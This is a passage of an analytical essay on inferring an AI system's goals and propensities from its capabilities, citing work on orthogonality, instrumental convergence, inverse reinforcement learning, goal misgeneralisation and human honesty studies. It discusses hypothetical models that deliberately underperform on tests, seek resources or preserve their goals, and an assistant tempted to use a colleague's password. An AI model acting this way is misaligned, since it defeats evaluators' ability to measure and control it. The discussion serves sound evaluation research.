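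Deception, which appears in both of the EU Code's lists, is a difficult case. A system that can't keep a false story straight won't deceive many people, even if it is inclined to lie. If an evaluator counts only successful lies, stronger incentives to lie may seem to have no effect on such a system. Counting failed attempts as well would help, since they are also evidence of a tendency to lie.

Responding to an incentive takes some ability. Suppose an assistant would be rewarded for hiding a mistake but doesn't realize this. It will tell the truth whether the reward is large or small, just as a scrupulous assistant would. To tell the two apart, the evaluator could test whether the assistant can work out what it would gain by hiding the mistake. So a capability test can help to interpret a test of propensity, even though it can't replace one.

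Difficulty can also discourage an attempt. A burglar may leave a house alone because the lock looks hard to pick. Suppose B, with the strong incentive, tried to exploit hard flaws in only 20% of sessions instead of 80%. Its break-ins would fall from 720 per 1,000 sessions with easy flaws to 60 with hard ones. Lack of ability alone would explain a fall to 240, and the rest would come from trying less often. An evaluator who counted only break-ins might attribute the whole fall to lack of ability.

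Carefulness seems to be both an ability and a tendency. Jo and Wilson describe statistical models in which someone who has every skill a question requires may still "slip", or get it wrong through inattention. Someone who checks her work will slip less often and score higher, even if she has learned nothing new. A reward for accuracy could also raise her score, just as the promise of a bonus apparently improved Dalembert's rebounding.

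Jo and Wilson also propose a model for AI systems that can choose how long to reason. The amount of computing a system uses depends partly on the question and partly on its "deliberation propensity", so a model intended to help measure capability includes a propensity. Suppose a system scores 70% when it reasons briefly and 90% when it reasons at length. On Harding and Sharadin's account, it would have the ability to score 90%, which psychologists would call its maximum performance. But a customer whose system usually reasons briefly will get results closer to 70%.

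We can separate capability from propensity by asking whether a system can find its own mistakes when told to check (capability) and whether it checks without being told (propensity). This supports Voudouris and colleagues' claim that the concepts are distinct, but an ordinary exam score will still mix them.

The hardest case is a system that doesn't try, because it can look just like one that lacks the ability. Suppose a model always adds one to the correct total. It says that 23 + 34 is 58 and 24 + 34 is 59, and rewording the question makes no difference. Like Socrates's expert liar, the model needs to know the right answer to avoid it so consistently. Yet it passes both of Harding and Sharadin's checks for trying to add, so an evaluator who relied on them would wrongly conclude that it was trying and failing. Harding and Sharadin say that their checks won't always be adequate, and their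 broader standard does better here, because "adding and then adding one" explains the answers better than "adding" does. But a model whose deliberate mistakes were less regular would be harder to catch.

Harding and Sharadin raise another problem for their own account. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to try to write hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, in which case their account says that it can write hate speech, even though it seems natural to say that it no longer can.

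They mention a possible amendment, which would require that some way of producing the behaviour be practically available to the model. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. The amendment gives the natural answer about the perfectly trained model, but it would make what a model can do depend partly on what it is likely to do, so capability and propensity would no longer be fully independent, even as concepts.

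Under the amendment, calling a model "unable" could also make it sound safer than it is. Someone with access to the model's weights might undo the training in an afternoon. Harding and Sharadin would count the retrained system as a different model, so it would still be true that the original was unable. A developer who plans to publish the weights therefore needs to know what the model can do both before and after retraining.

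## What theory says about inferring goals from competence

The doctor, the chess master and the flaw-finding model are each good at one kind of task. AI theorists have asked what would follow if a system were good at reasoning in general. Perhaps enough intelligence would lead it to want sensible things, or perhaps it would seek money and influence whatever else it wanted. If neither is true, we might still hope to infer its goals by watching what it does.

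### Whether intelligence limits what an agent can want

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent's intelligence puts little limit on what its final goals could be. His orthogonality thesis is that "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could have a great deal of this skill and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

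He allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for complicated ends. A mind that could alter itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions rule out very little, so even a superintelligent system could have almost any end.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is morally right, and that believing this would move it to act. David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, because action also takes a desire. If Hume was right, the objection fails. Bostrom accepts this reply but says he doesn't need it. Even if some beliefs can motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might also have a design so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

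He also separates intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense that some philosophers use. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man might still be excellent at planning, and could schedule all his dental work for Tuesdays.

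### An agent that can think about its ends

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that people who use the orthogonality thesis to argue that AI threatens humanity use "intelligence" in two senses. These people mean general intelligence, like ours but greater, when they say that a superintelligent system would escape human control, but they mean only skill at reaching an end that someone has supplied when they say that intelligence can serve any end.

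Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. To become dangerous, it would have to think about things outside the game. It might realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. But a system that can think about banks and bribes should also be able to consider that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no good reason why it would have the first kind of thought and not the second. Humans sometimes reflect on their goals and change them.

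This is a good objection to the assumption that a general reasoner would never examine its ends, but it is less clear that examining them would change them. An adult who lets a child win at chess decides that the child's enjoyment matters more than winning, but she already cared about the child. A system that cared only about Go could understand why people value other things and still have no reason, by its own standards, to stop playing.

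Müller and Cannon consider two replies of this sort. One is that no goal is really better than another, so reflection has nothing to discover. The other is that an agent could see what is right and have no motive to do it, which is roughly how externalists describe the amoralist. They answer that both are substantial assumptions that need defending, and they are right that the usual argument leaves them unstated.

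Even if Müller and Cannon are right about reflection, we can't predict where it would lead. They think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate that view. They also accept the orthogonality thesis for skill at reaching given ends, which is the kind of skill that most capability tests measure. So both sides should agree that we can't infer the model's final ends from its score of 17 out of 20 for finding planted flaws.

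### Possible combinations and likely ones

Even if every combination of intelligence and ends is possible, some could be much more common than others, so ability could still be evidence about ends. Similarly, a man of any height can have any job, but one who is 2.1 metres tall is far more likely than average to play professional basketball.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people exaggerate the chance of hostile AI by defending a modest claim about possibility and then relying on a stronger one. Bostrom's own statement of the orthogonality thesis is the modest one. He says in a footnote that it concerns what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a system a particular end. He also expects that we could predict some of a system's behaviour if we knew who was building it, what they wanted it to do, and whether they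 were competent enough to succeed.

We have reason to expect some connection between a model's abilities and its ends, because training produces both. Suppose one developer rewards its models for finding flaws and reporting them. Its better flaw-finders will probably also be its more reliable reporters. Another developer rewards its models for breaking into practice networks, so its better flaw-finders may be more inclined to exploit what they find. We therefore need to know which developer made a model before we can infer much from a high score about whether it will report flaws or exploit them.

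*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, another online essay, gives a different reason to expect a connection. It argues that an agent's beliefs and values don't separate cleanly, so some of its values may change as it learns more about the world. A person who wants to please the gods will want something else, or at least something more specific, after deciding that there are no gods. If so, ends are less likely to stay fixed as ability grows, but this doesn't show that all capable agents come to want the same things.

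### Whether competence makes some instrumental ends likely

Bostrom thinks we can predict some of what an intelligent agent will want as a means, even if we know almost nothing about its final ends. This is his instrumental convergence thesis. Some things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final ends and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

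- staying in existence, since an agent that still exists can go on working towards its end;
- keeping its present final ends, since an agent with different ends would stop working towards these;
- improving its own reasoning and knowledge;
- better technology;
- more resources, such as energy, matter and computing power.

Competence is supposed to make conduct more predictable here, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that things like extra resources would help it reach its goals. Even an agent with modest goals might keep seeking them. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking the count indefinitely, as long as it had nothing better to do.

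He makes several qualifications. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may not need to become cleverer itself. One that arrives after its rivals have taken everything may gain nothing by trying to expand. And even if we know that an agent will seek resources, we may not foresee how, since it may use methods we haven't thought of.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to have to what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. An agent whose only end was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

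According to Gallow, saying that acquiring things would have little downside for a superintelligence assumes something about its desires, because a downside is something an agent doesn't want. If its desires could be anything, it might hate interrupting its work even for a second to acquire something.

### What follows if desires are random

To test the thesis more precisely, Gallow imagines a perfectly rational agent called Sia, whose desires someone has picked at random. Each way the world might turn out, *W*, satisfies her desires to some degree *D*(*W*). If *P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*) is the probability of *W* if she chooses act A, then the value of A to her is

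EU(A) = Σ *P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*) × *D*(*W*)

and she chooses the act with the highest value. Gallow assumes that we don't expect her to like any outcome more than any other, that she is as likely to like an outcome by a given amount more than average as by that amount less, and that knowing how much she likes some outcomes tells us nothing about the rest.

It follows that, for any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is dancing the Macarena. But when she has three or more acts to choose from, some can still be more likely than others to be her first choice.

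For example, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. If our uncertainty about each *D*(*W*) has the same bell-shaped distribution, then our uncertainty about EU(A) is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of A's outcomes. That square root is 1 for an act that is certain to produce one outcome, and √(4 × (1/4)²) = 1/2 for an act that could equally well produce any of four. It is smaller for the second act because liking one outcome and disliking another tend to cancel out. The more certain act is therefore more likely to be Sia's favourite, and also more likely to be the one she likes least. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the three acts have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen.

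Sia's second bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that she is certain to choose the first prize. Keeping them gives her whichever of two outcomes she now prefers, while changing them gives her a third. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two times out of three.

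She is also biased towards actions that give her more choices later. Suppose she sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. She will take the first only if she likes it best of the ten, so nine times out of ten she will wait.

This differs from a desire for power or survival, and in one of Gallow's examples it favors risking death. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Because playing can lead to many more choices, an agent with random desires that picks a whole plan at the start is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

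Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He also warns that something can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

These results depend heavily on Gallow's third assumption, that we can't infer how much Sia likes one outcome from how much she likes another. Many familiar ends don't fit this assumption. Someone who prefers 100 paperclips to 99 probably prefers 101 to 100, and an agent with such an end would have an obvious use for more wire. Gallow is answering an argument made without any knowledge of the agent's desires, so his assumption is fair in that debate. But nobody picks a trained system's desires at random, and Gallow says it is reasonable to think that training for a task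 makes a desire to do that task more likely, though he sets this point aside for the sake of argument. His paper therefore gives little reassurance about any particular system, but it does show that intelligence alone doesn't lead to most of the items on Bostrom's list.

Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require even the bias towards keeping one's ends. An agent that gives up an end no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to anything it wants. This seems right about the agent after the change. Before the change, though, the agent still has the end and can foresee that giving it up will make achieving it less likely, which is the comparison Sia makes.

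### More resources rather than what?

Nathaniel Sharadin, who also co-wrote the account of capability based on trying, raises a different problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He asks what it means for an act to promote an end. The natural answer is that the act makes success more probable, but he argues that we always have to name the alternative we are comparing it with.

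He gives the example of Brett, for whom eating people would serve almost any goal better than eating poison would. It would be misleading to conclude that Brett has a reason to eat people whatever his other options are, and nobody needs to avoid him unless those two are likely to be his only choices.

Similarly, almost any end is easier to achieve with vast resources than with none, but agents will rarely have to choose between the two. Sharadin rejects the alarming claim, that almost any end is better served by pursuing vast resources than moderate ones. A person who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with a dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to belong to the middle class would be worse off with the million.

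An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible seems different, since it could always use another computer. Sharadin replies that having vast resources would help such an agent, but trying to get them is harder than trying to get moderate ones and may fail more disastrously. He also says nobody has shown that most possible ends are open-ended in this way.

Bostrom could answer the gum example as he did the paperclip one, by saying that a buyer who cared about nothing else might spend the million on making sure the gum was real. Sharadin thinks that reasons like this are usually extremely weak, which seems right, but a weak reason can still determine what an agent does if the agent has no competing reason. Most people have stronger reasons to do other things. Whether an artificial agent would stop checking depends on what else it cares about and what it would have to give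 up to continue, and we can't learn either from how intelligent it is.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the idea that power is useful for most ends has at least some truth, but may not help much in predicting what agents will do. Without knowing an agent's final ends, we can't always say which of its options would give it more power. He thinks the idea is more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) supports Gallow's view that arguments for power-seeking need more substantial assumptions about the agents involved.

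Instrumental reasoning is much more useful when we know something about an agent's end. Suppose a company tells a coding assistant to get a program working by morning, and the assistant comes across a colleague's password that would let it finish the job. If it is trying to complete the task, it has some reason to use the password, whatever its final ends are. A more capable assistant is more likely to notice this. But it may also care about having permission, and its programming skill doesn't show whether it does.

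### Many ends for the same behaviour

Perhaps we should infer a system's ends from what it does rather than from what it is able to do. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied a formal version of this problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer chooses a reward function, which gives a number to each situation. The system then learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that gets as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, we see the policy and have to work out the reward function.

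Ng and Russell assumed that the policy was the best possible one for some reward function *R*. This means that no single departure from it would earn more:

*Q*<sub>R</sub>(*s*, π(*s*)) ≥ *Q*<sub>R</sub>(*s*, *a*)

for every situation *s* and action *a*. Here π(*s*) is what the policy does in situation *s*, and *Q*<sub>R</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the total reward to expect from doing *a* now and following the policy afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less.

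Many reward functions satisfy this condition for the same policy. If *R* is zero everywhere, both sides are zero, so any behaviour counts as optimal. Doubling every reward also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. More importantly, quite different ends can lead to the same acts. The assistant that reports flaws to a grateful customer would do so whether its goal was security or approval.

Ng and Russell suggested ways to choose among the candidate reward functions, such as favoring those that make the observed policy clearly better than the alternatives and those with small or simple rewards. These criteria are sensible, but an agent's real ends may be complicated, and it may only slightly prefer its policy to the alternatives.

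### When the agent may not be rational

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann drop the assumption that the agent chooses well, which makes the problem harder. People make mistakes, so to work out what they want (the reward), we also have to work out how they turn it into actions (the planner). We see only the policy that the two produce together.

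Suppose three assistants each come across real flaws and harmless oddities in a program. The first gets 1 point of reward for reporting a real flaw, −1 for reporting a harmless oddity and nothing for keeping quiet, and it chooses whatever earns most. The second has the opposite rewards and is anti-rational, meaning it always chooses whatever earns least. The third has no goal and follows a fixed rule.

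**Invented example: three assistants that act alike**

| | Reward for reporting a real flaw | Reward for reporting a harmless oddity | Reward for keeping quiet | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, reward *R* | 1 | −1 | 0 | Highest reward | Reports only real flaws |
| Anti-rational, reward −*R* | −1 | 1 | 0 | Lowest reward | Reports only real flaws |
| Fixed habit | None | None | None | Follows a rule | Reports only real flaws |

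No further observation would distinguish the first two assistants, because the option with the highest *R* always has the lowest −*R*. This holds in new situations and for plans with many steps. The third assistant will also match them as long as its rule covers every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't do enough to rule out an anti-rational assistant, which has the opposite goal and plans to defeat it, at least when we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that gives the explanation. Putting a minus sign in front of the reward and another in front of the planner adds only a few symbols, however complicated the agent is. The explanation that the assistant acts from fixed habit, with no goal, is also short. Any program that describes a planner and a reward can already produce the agent's behaviour, so a program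 that produces the behaviour without mentioning a goal needs to be hardly any longer.

They argue that the true account of a human being may well do worse on this measure, because it would have to separate what the person wants from her biases and mistakes, while the habit account only has to describe what she does. A chess master who loses a game may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well, and her moves would be the same in either case.

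All three accounts predict the same behaviour from the assistant as it is now, so it may not matter which is true unless someone changes the assistant. Then it matters a great deal. Suppose an update makes the assistant better at getting whatever reward it has. If it is rational, it carries on as before. If it is acting from habit, it also carries on as before, because it has no reward to get. But if it is anti-rational, it starts hiding real flaws and reporting harmless oddities. So a developer who plans to make a system more capable can't assume, from its past behaviour alone, that the new version will behave the same way.

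### How assumptions and new situations help

In practice, we often judge correctly what people want. When someone puts her hand on a hot stove, screams and pulls it away, we assume that she dislikes pain and is acting sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann don't deny that such assumptions work, but they argue that the assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the observed behaviour.

A capability test can support an assumption of this kind. If a model told to find flaws finds 17 of 20, it seems to be good at doing what it is trying to do, and it would be strange if it were anti-rational whenever nobody gave it instructions. This is good evidence if the model was trying to find flaws during the test. The test doesn't prove the assumption, because an anti-rational model whose goal was to miss the flaws would get the same score, but there is little reason to expect anyone's training to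 produce such a model.

If we assume that an agent is rational, watching how it acts in new situations can rule out many of its possible ends. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh separated the uncertainty that comes from watching an agent in only one environment from the uncertainty that no environment could remove, such as whether all its rewards are twice as large. An experimenter who can choose the environments can greatly reduce the first kind.

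It would be useful to test the assistant that reports flaws with a customer who doesn't want bad news. Even thousands of sessions with grateful customers might not reveal which end it has.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues showed how this can happen in a trained system. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies, and rewarded them for reaching a coin. During training, the obstacles varied from level to level, but the coin was always at the far right end.

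The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent could still avoid obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran to the end of the level and often missed the coin on the way. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its abilities in the new situation but used them for something its designers had not intended. Falling into a pit would instead have shown a lack of ability.

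During training, the agent earned the same reward for going to the coin as for going to the right-hand end, so nobody could tell from its record which it had learned to do. It would have earned an excellent score for collecting coins on new levels of the same kind. That score would have been correct, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from it that the agent's goal was to collect coins.

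When the researchers put the coin elsewhere in a small proportion of the training levels, the agent missed it less often at test. We would expect this if the agent had been missing the coin because its training levels were too similar. To make this change, the designers had to realise that the coin's position mattered.

In another of their games, agents used keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening a chest. Training had more chests than keys, so picking up another key always made sense. When the researchers made chests scarce and keys plentiful, the agents kept collecting keys they couldn't use, as if the keys were an end in themselves rather than a means of opening chests.

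We should be cautious about saying that these agents had ends. The CoinRun agent may have wanted to reach the end of the level, or it may just have had a habit of moving right. The experiment reveals a disposition, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives us no reason to expect behaviour alone to show which description is true.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. The cheese had always been near the top right-hand corner in training, and the agent tended to go there even when the cheese was somewhere else. The researchers found parts of the agent's network that tracked where the cheese was, and by altering them they could partly control where the agent went. The agent still had information about the cheese and sometimes used it,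 so it is too simple to say that its only goal was to reach the corner.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to prevent an agent from learning a substitute for the intended goal. It compared ordinary training on randomly chosen levels with methods that seek out levels where the agent does much worse than it could. Levels that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute may be so rare in random training that an agent can ignore them and lose little reward overall. The other methods concentrate on those levels. In simple grid worlds they were more robust than random training, though they didn't always succeed.

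How far these results apply to language models is less certain. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*, gave the language model Gopher example conversations in which it had to ask for the values of unknown variables before working out a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, Gopher sometimes asked an unnecessary question before answering. This resembles the agent that ran past the coin, since every example had involved asking something. But it falls far short of showing that a language model has acquired an unintended end that it will pursue across many situations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* challenges the use of goal misgeneralisation in arguments about language models, and suggests that some arguments for power-seeking may depend heavily on technical assumptions about how a system is built.

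## What tests of people found about ability and character

Employers face this problem in practice when they hire someone because of a test score and then depend on how she works for years. Psychologists have therefore compared what workers can do with what they usually do. They have also tried to test honesty directly by giving people chances to cheat.

### Best and ordinary performance

The American psychologist Lee Cronbach divided the tests used to select staff into two kinds. Tests of maximum performance, such as tests of reasoning or of a particular skill, encourage candidates to score as well as they can. Tests of typical performance investigate "not what the person can do but what he does", as Cronbach is quoted in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008). He gave the example of courtesy, which most applicants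 can manage for the length of an interview, though the employer wants to know whether they will be courteous in their daily work.

In 1988, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli applied the distinction to performance at work. On their account, people show their maximum performance when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep up the effort only briefly. They show their typical performance when they are not thinking about evaluation, have not been told to do their best, and work for a long time. Most real situations fall in between.

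The study covered 1,370 supermarket cashiers. The researchers measured typical performance by the average number of items each cashier scanned and the number of entries she had to cancel over her ordinary shifts. They measured maximum performance by speed and accuracy during several timed observation periods. The correlations between the two were low, roughly .1 to .3, so ranking the cashiers by the timed sessions would have produced a very different order from ranking them by their ordinary shifts.

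Maximum performance, as Sackett later described it, is what a person can produce on demand, not the best result they have ever had. In his own example, he can make seven out of ten free throws when he concentrates, and if he once made ten in a row, that was probably luck. Klehe and Latham complain that several studies ignored this distinction and counted a worker's best result in ordinary work as her maximum.

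### What a correlation of .42 is worth

Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, pooled the research and estimated the correlation at .42. This is higher than the cashiers' figures, perhaps partly because such estimates usually correct for measurement error, which makes two things look less closely related than they are. Employers have to work with imperfect measurements, so they should expect a lower figure.

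If both kinds of performance follow bell curves, a correlation of .42 means that whichever of two workers performs better when tested will also perform better day to day about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) gives a hypothetical example of what an employer could do with a correlation of almost the same size, .40. In the example, 400 people take a test and then do a job.

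**Hypothetical example: how people with each test score do the job**

| Job performance | Low score (100 people) | Middle score (200 people) | High score (100 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Above average | 11% | 12% | 30% |
| Adequate | 40% | 72% | 53% |
| Unacceptable | 47% | 8% | 2% |

This test would be well worth using. An employer who hired only high scorers would get two unacceptable workers in every 100, compared with about 16 if she hired at random. But she would also turn away 53 low scorers who would have done at least an adequate job, and she would miss 18 of the 33 superior workers. The test would improve her results over many hires, but she would still be unsure about any one applicant.

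Tests of general intelligence predict job performance only weakly. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of .16 before any corrections. At that level, the higher-scoring of two workers would do the job better about 55 times in 100.

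Even a good record of someone's typical performance may not show their character. The National Research Council warns that a measure of job performance can omit important parts of the job. For example, the number of items a cashier scans in a shift doesn't show whether she steals from the till.

### Why the two come apart

Sackett and his co-authors attributed the difference between people's performance under observation and over an ordinary week mostly to motivation. Everyone tries hard when observed, so differences between people come from ability. Over an ordinary week, people also differ in how hard they try. A capability test resembles the observed condition because it is meant to elicit a model's best performance.

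Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this explanation by asking students to spend an hour and a half looking up the prices of computer parts on two retailers' websites. The researchers had blocked the quick-search function, so the students had to click through the catalogues and tell apart products with nearly identical names. Under maximum conditions the students tried harder, and their results depended less on how much effort they made and more on how much they knew and how skilfully they searched.

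This is good evidence for the explanation, although 90 minutes in a laboratory is not much like a job. The task was also so dull that eight students walked out and gave up their reward. The final results came from 138 students who stayed, so the experiment probably left out some of the least motivated students.

*Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance*, a 2007 study of 96 programmers and 181 cash vault employees, found that general mental ability was related to maximum performance but not to typical performance. Klehe and Latham point out that the study measured the two kinds of performance on different things, so a gap between them, like one between a person's best typing and her ordinary filing, might have nothing to do with effort.

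Klehe and Latham had MBA students rate their classmates twice on the same 13 kinds of teamwork, such as coordinating work with the rest of the group. One rating covered typical behaviour and the other covered a five-day period in which the students had reason to do their best. Tests of what the students knew about teamwork and how well they could do it predicted both ratings, but the students' motivation predicted only typical teamwork.

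Ability and motivation were correlated at .44, so a student's ability gave some indication of what she would choose to do. Klehe and Latham had expected this, because people are less likely to choose a course of action if they don't believe it will work. A student who knows how to settle a quarrel has more reason to step in than one who would make it worse.

The correlation may also come from how Klehe and Latham measured motivation. They interviewed 79 of the students about decisions they had made and what they would do in future situations. A student who knew what good teamwork looked like could have given better answers without being any keener to do it. The interviews did predict typical teamwork, so they measured more than the ability to say the right thing, but they may have partly measured that ability too.

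### Intelligence and personality

Effort is only one part of character, and a hard-working person can still be dishonest. If intelligent people tended to be more honest or self-controlled, an ability test would also give an employer some information about these traits.

In *Meta-Analytic Relations between Personality and Cognitive Ability* (2023), Kevin Stanek and Deniz Ones assembled 60,690 correlations between 79 personality traits and 97 abilities, using data from millions of people. The best-known link is between cognitive ability and openness, a trait that includes curiosity and an interest in ideas. Stanek and Ones also found other links, including some between particular abilities and narrower parts of conscientiousness, which covers self-discipline, orderliness and reliability.

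General intelligence is only weakly related to the broad traits nearest to self-control and honesty. Another large review, by Jeromy Anglim and colleagues (2022), covered the five traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. Intelligence correlated most strongly with openness (.20) and with neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood (−.09). Its correlations with conscientiousness and with agreeableness, which includes compassion and consideration for others, were weaker. Even if the correlation with conscientiousness were .09, the more intelligent of two people would be the more conscientious only about 53 times in 100.

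These figures come mostly from questionnaires in which people describe themselves, so they show that intelligence is only weakly related to how conscientious or kind people say they are. Researchers who want to measure honesty itself have to observe what people do.

### Children with a chance to cheat

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren many opportunities to cheat, lie or steal when it seemed that no one would find out. They published the results in *Studies in Deceit* (1928).

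In one test, children answered a set of questions and handed in their papers. The researchers secretly recorded the answers, returned the papers at their next visit, and asked the children to mark their own work from an answer key. They could then easily spot any answer a child had changed. In another test, children had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes closed, which is so difficult that a high score meant the child had almost certainly peeped. Other tests gave children a chance to keep coins that came with a puzzle, or to exaggerate their results in an athletic contest. The researchers also asked children whether they had cheated.

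Most children were honest in some tests and dishonest in others. The average correlation between one kind of test and another was about .23, so a child who altered her answers was only a little more likely than her classmates to keep a coin. Results were much more consistent when the researchers repeated the same kind of test some months later. Copying from an answer key the first time correlated at nearly .8 with copying from one the second time. Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn particular habits for particular situations and don't have a single general trait of honesty.

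A direct test of character therefore predicted behavior well when it closely resembled the situation researchers wanted to predict. Otherwise, its predictions were no better than those many ability tests make about job performance.

Hartshorne and May also found that more intelligent children cheated less. This may be because they had less to gain from cheating, not because they were more honest. Many of the opportunities involved schoolwork, and a child who already has 19 answers right out of 20 gains much less from the answer key than one who has eight. The finding can still help a teacher predict which pupils are likely to copy, but it is less useful to a shopkeeper, because children who are good at sums gain just as much from stealing a coin.

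### The situationists

The American philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used findings like these to argue that people are wrong about character, a position called situationism. Harman argued in 1999 that there is no good evidence for character traits as people ordinarily think of them, and that we habitually explain conduct by character when circumstances explain it better. Doris makes a narrower claim in *Lack of Character* (2002). He accepts that people have "local" traits, such as honesty when marking their own tests, but denies that many people have a general honesty that would show in very different situations.

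Both also relied on experiments in which a small change in circumstances had a large effect. John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) asked seminary students to walk to another building and give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 10% of those who were running late. Some of the students were going to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference to whether they helped. Like the studies of ethics professors, this result gives little reason to think that moral knowledge predicts good conduct.

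The experiment shows that being in a hurry greatly affects whether people stop to help. It can't show that the students lacked stable characters, because Darley and Batson watched each of them only once. Perhaps the 10% who stopped despite being late would have stopped almost anywhere. The children's results are better evidence for situationism because Hartshorne and May tested the same children repeatedly.

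The situations in famous psychology experiments don't predict individual behaviour very precisely either. When David Funder and Daniel Ozer (1983) converted the effects in several of these experiments into correlations, they got figures of about .4. Anyone who thinks a correlation of that size is too low for character to matter would have to conclude the same about circumstances.

Some defenders of Aristotle reply that virtue is rare, so we should expect most schoolchildren to lack it. This protects the idea of virtue but doesn't help an employer, who has to choose among ordinary applicants. A more practical reply is that the researchers decided which acts belonged together. A girl might change her answers to please her parents, and return a coin for the same reason. Her conduct would look inconsistent on a scale of honesty, but both acts would serve the same end, and someone who knew that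 end could have predicted them.

### Averaging many occasions

The psychologist Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that researchers had relied too heavily on single acts. One question is a poor test of a pupil's mathematics, because she might slip or guess. Epstein had students keep daily records of their feelings and behaviour. One day's record was a poor guide to another's, but averages over many odd-numbered days often agreed closely with averages over many even-numbered days.

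The mathematics is simple. If any two occasions correlate at *r*, then the average of *k* occasions correlates with the average of another *k* at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If single tests of honesty correlate at .23 on average, as Hartshorne and May found, the average of nine tests would correlate with the average of nine others at about .73. So these children could have a general tendency towards honesty that barely shows in any one test.

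The formula is less useful for predicting a single act. The average of nine tests would correlate with one further test at only about .41, and even an unlimited number of tests would not raise this above .48, the square root of .23. A shopkeeper can learn a lot from averages about how much stock she will lose in a year, but much less about whether someone left alone with the takings tonight will steal them.

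Walter Mischel and Philip Peake raised a further objection in 1982, after studying conscientiousness among students at Carleton College in Minnesota. Averaging repeated observations made a student's behaviour in one situation, such as attending lectures, much more predictable. It did far less to reveal a connection between behaviour in different situations, such as attending lectures and keeping a tidy room. Epstein's students mostly had similar days, so his results may partly reflect stable habits. To measure general honesty, a researcher needs to average over different temptations as well as many days.

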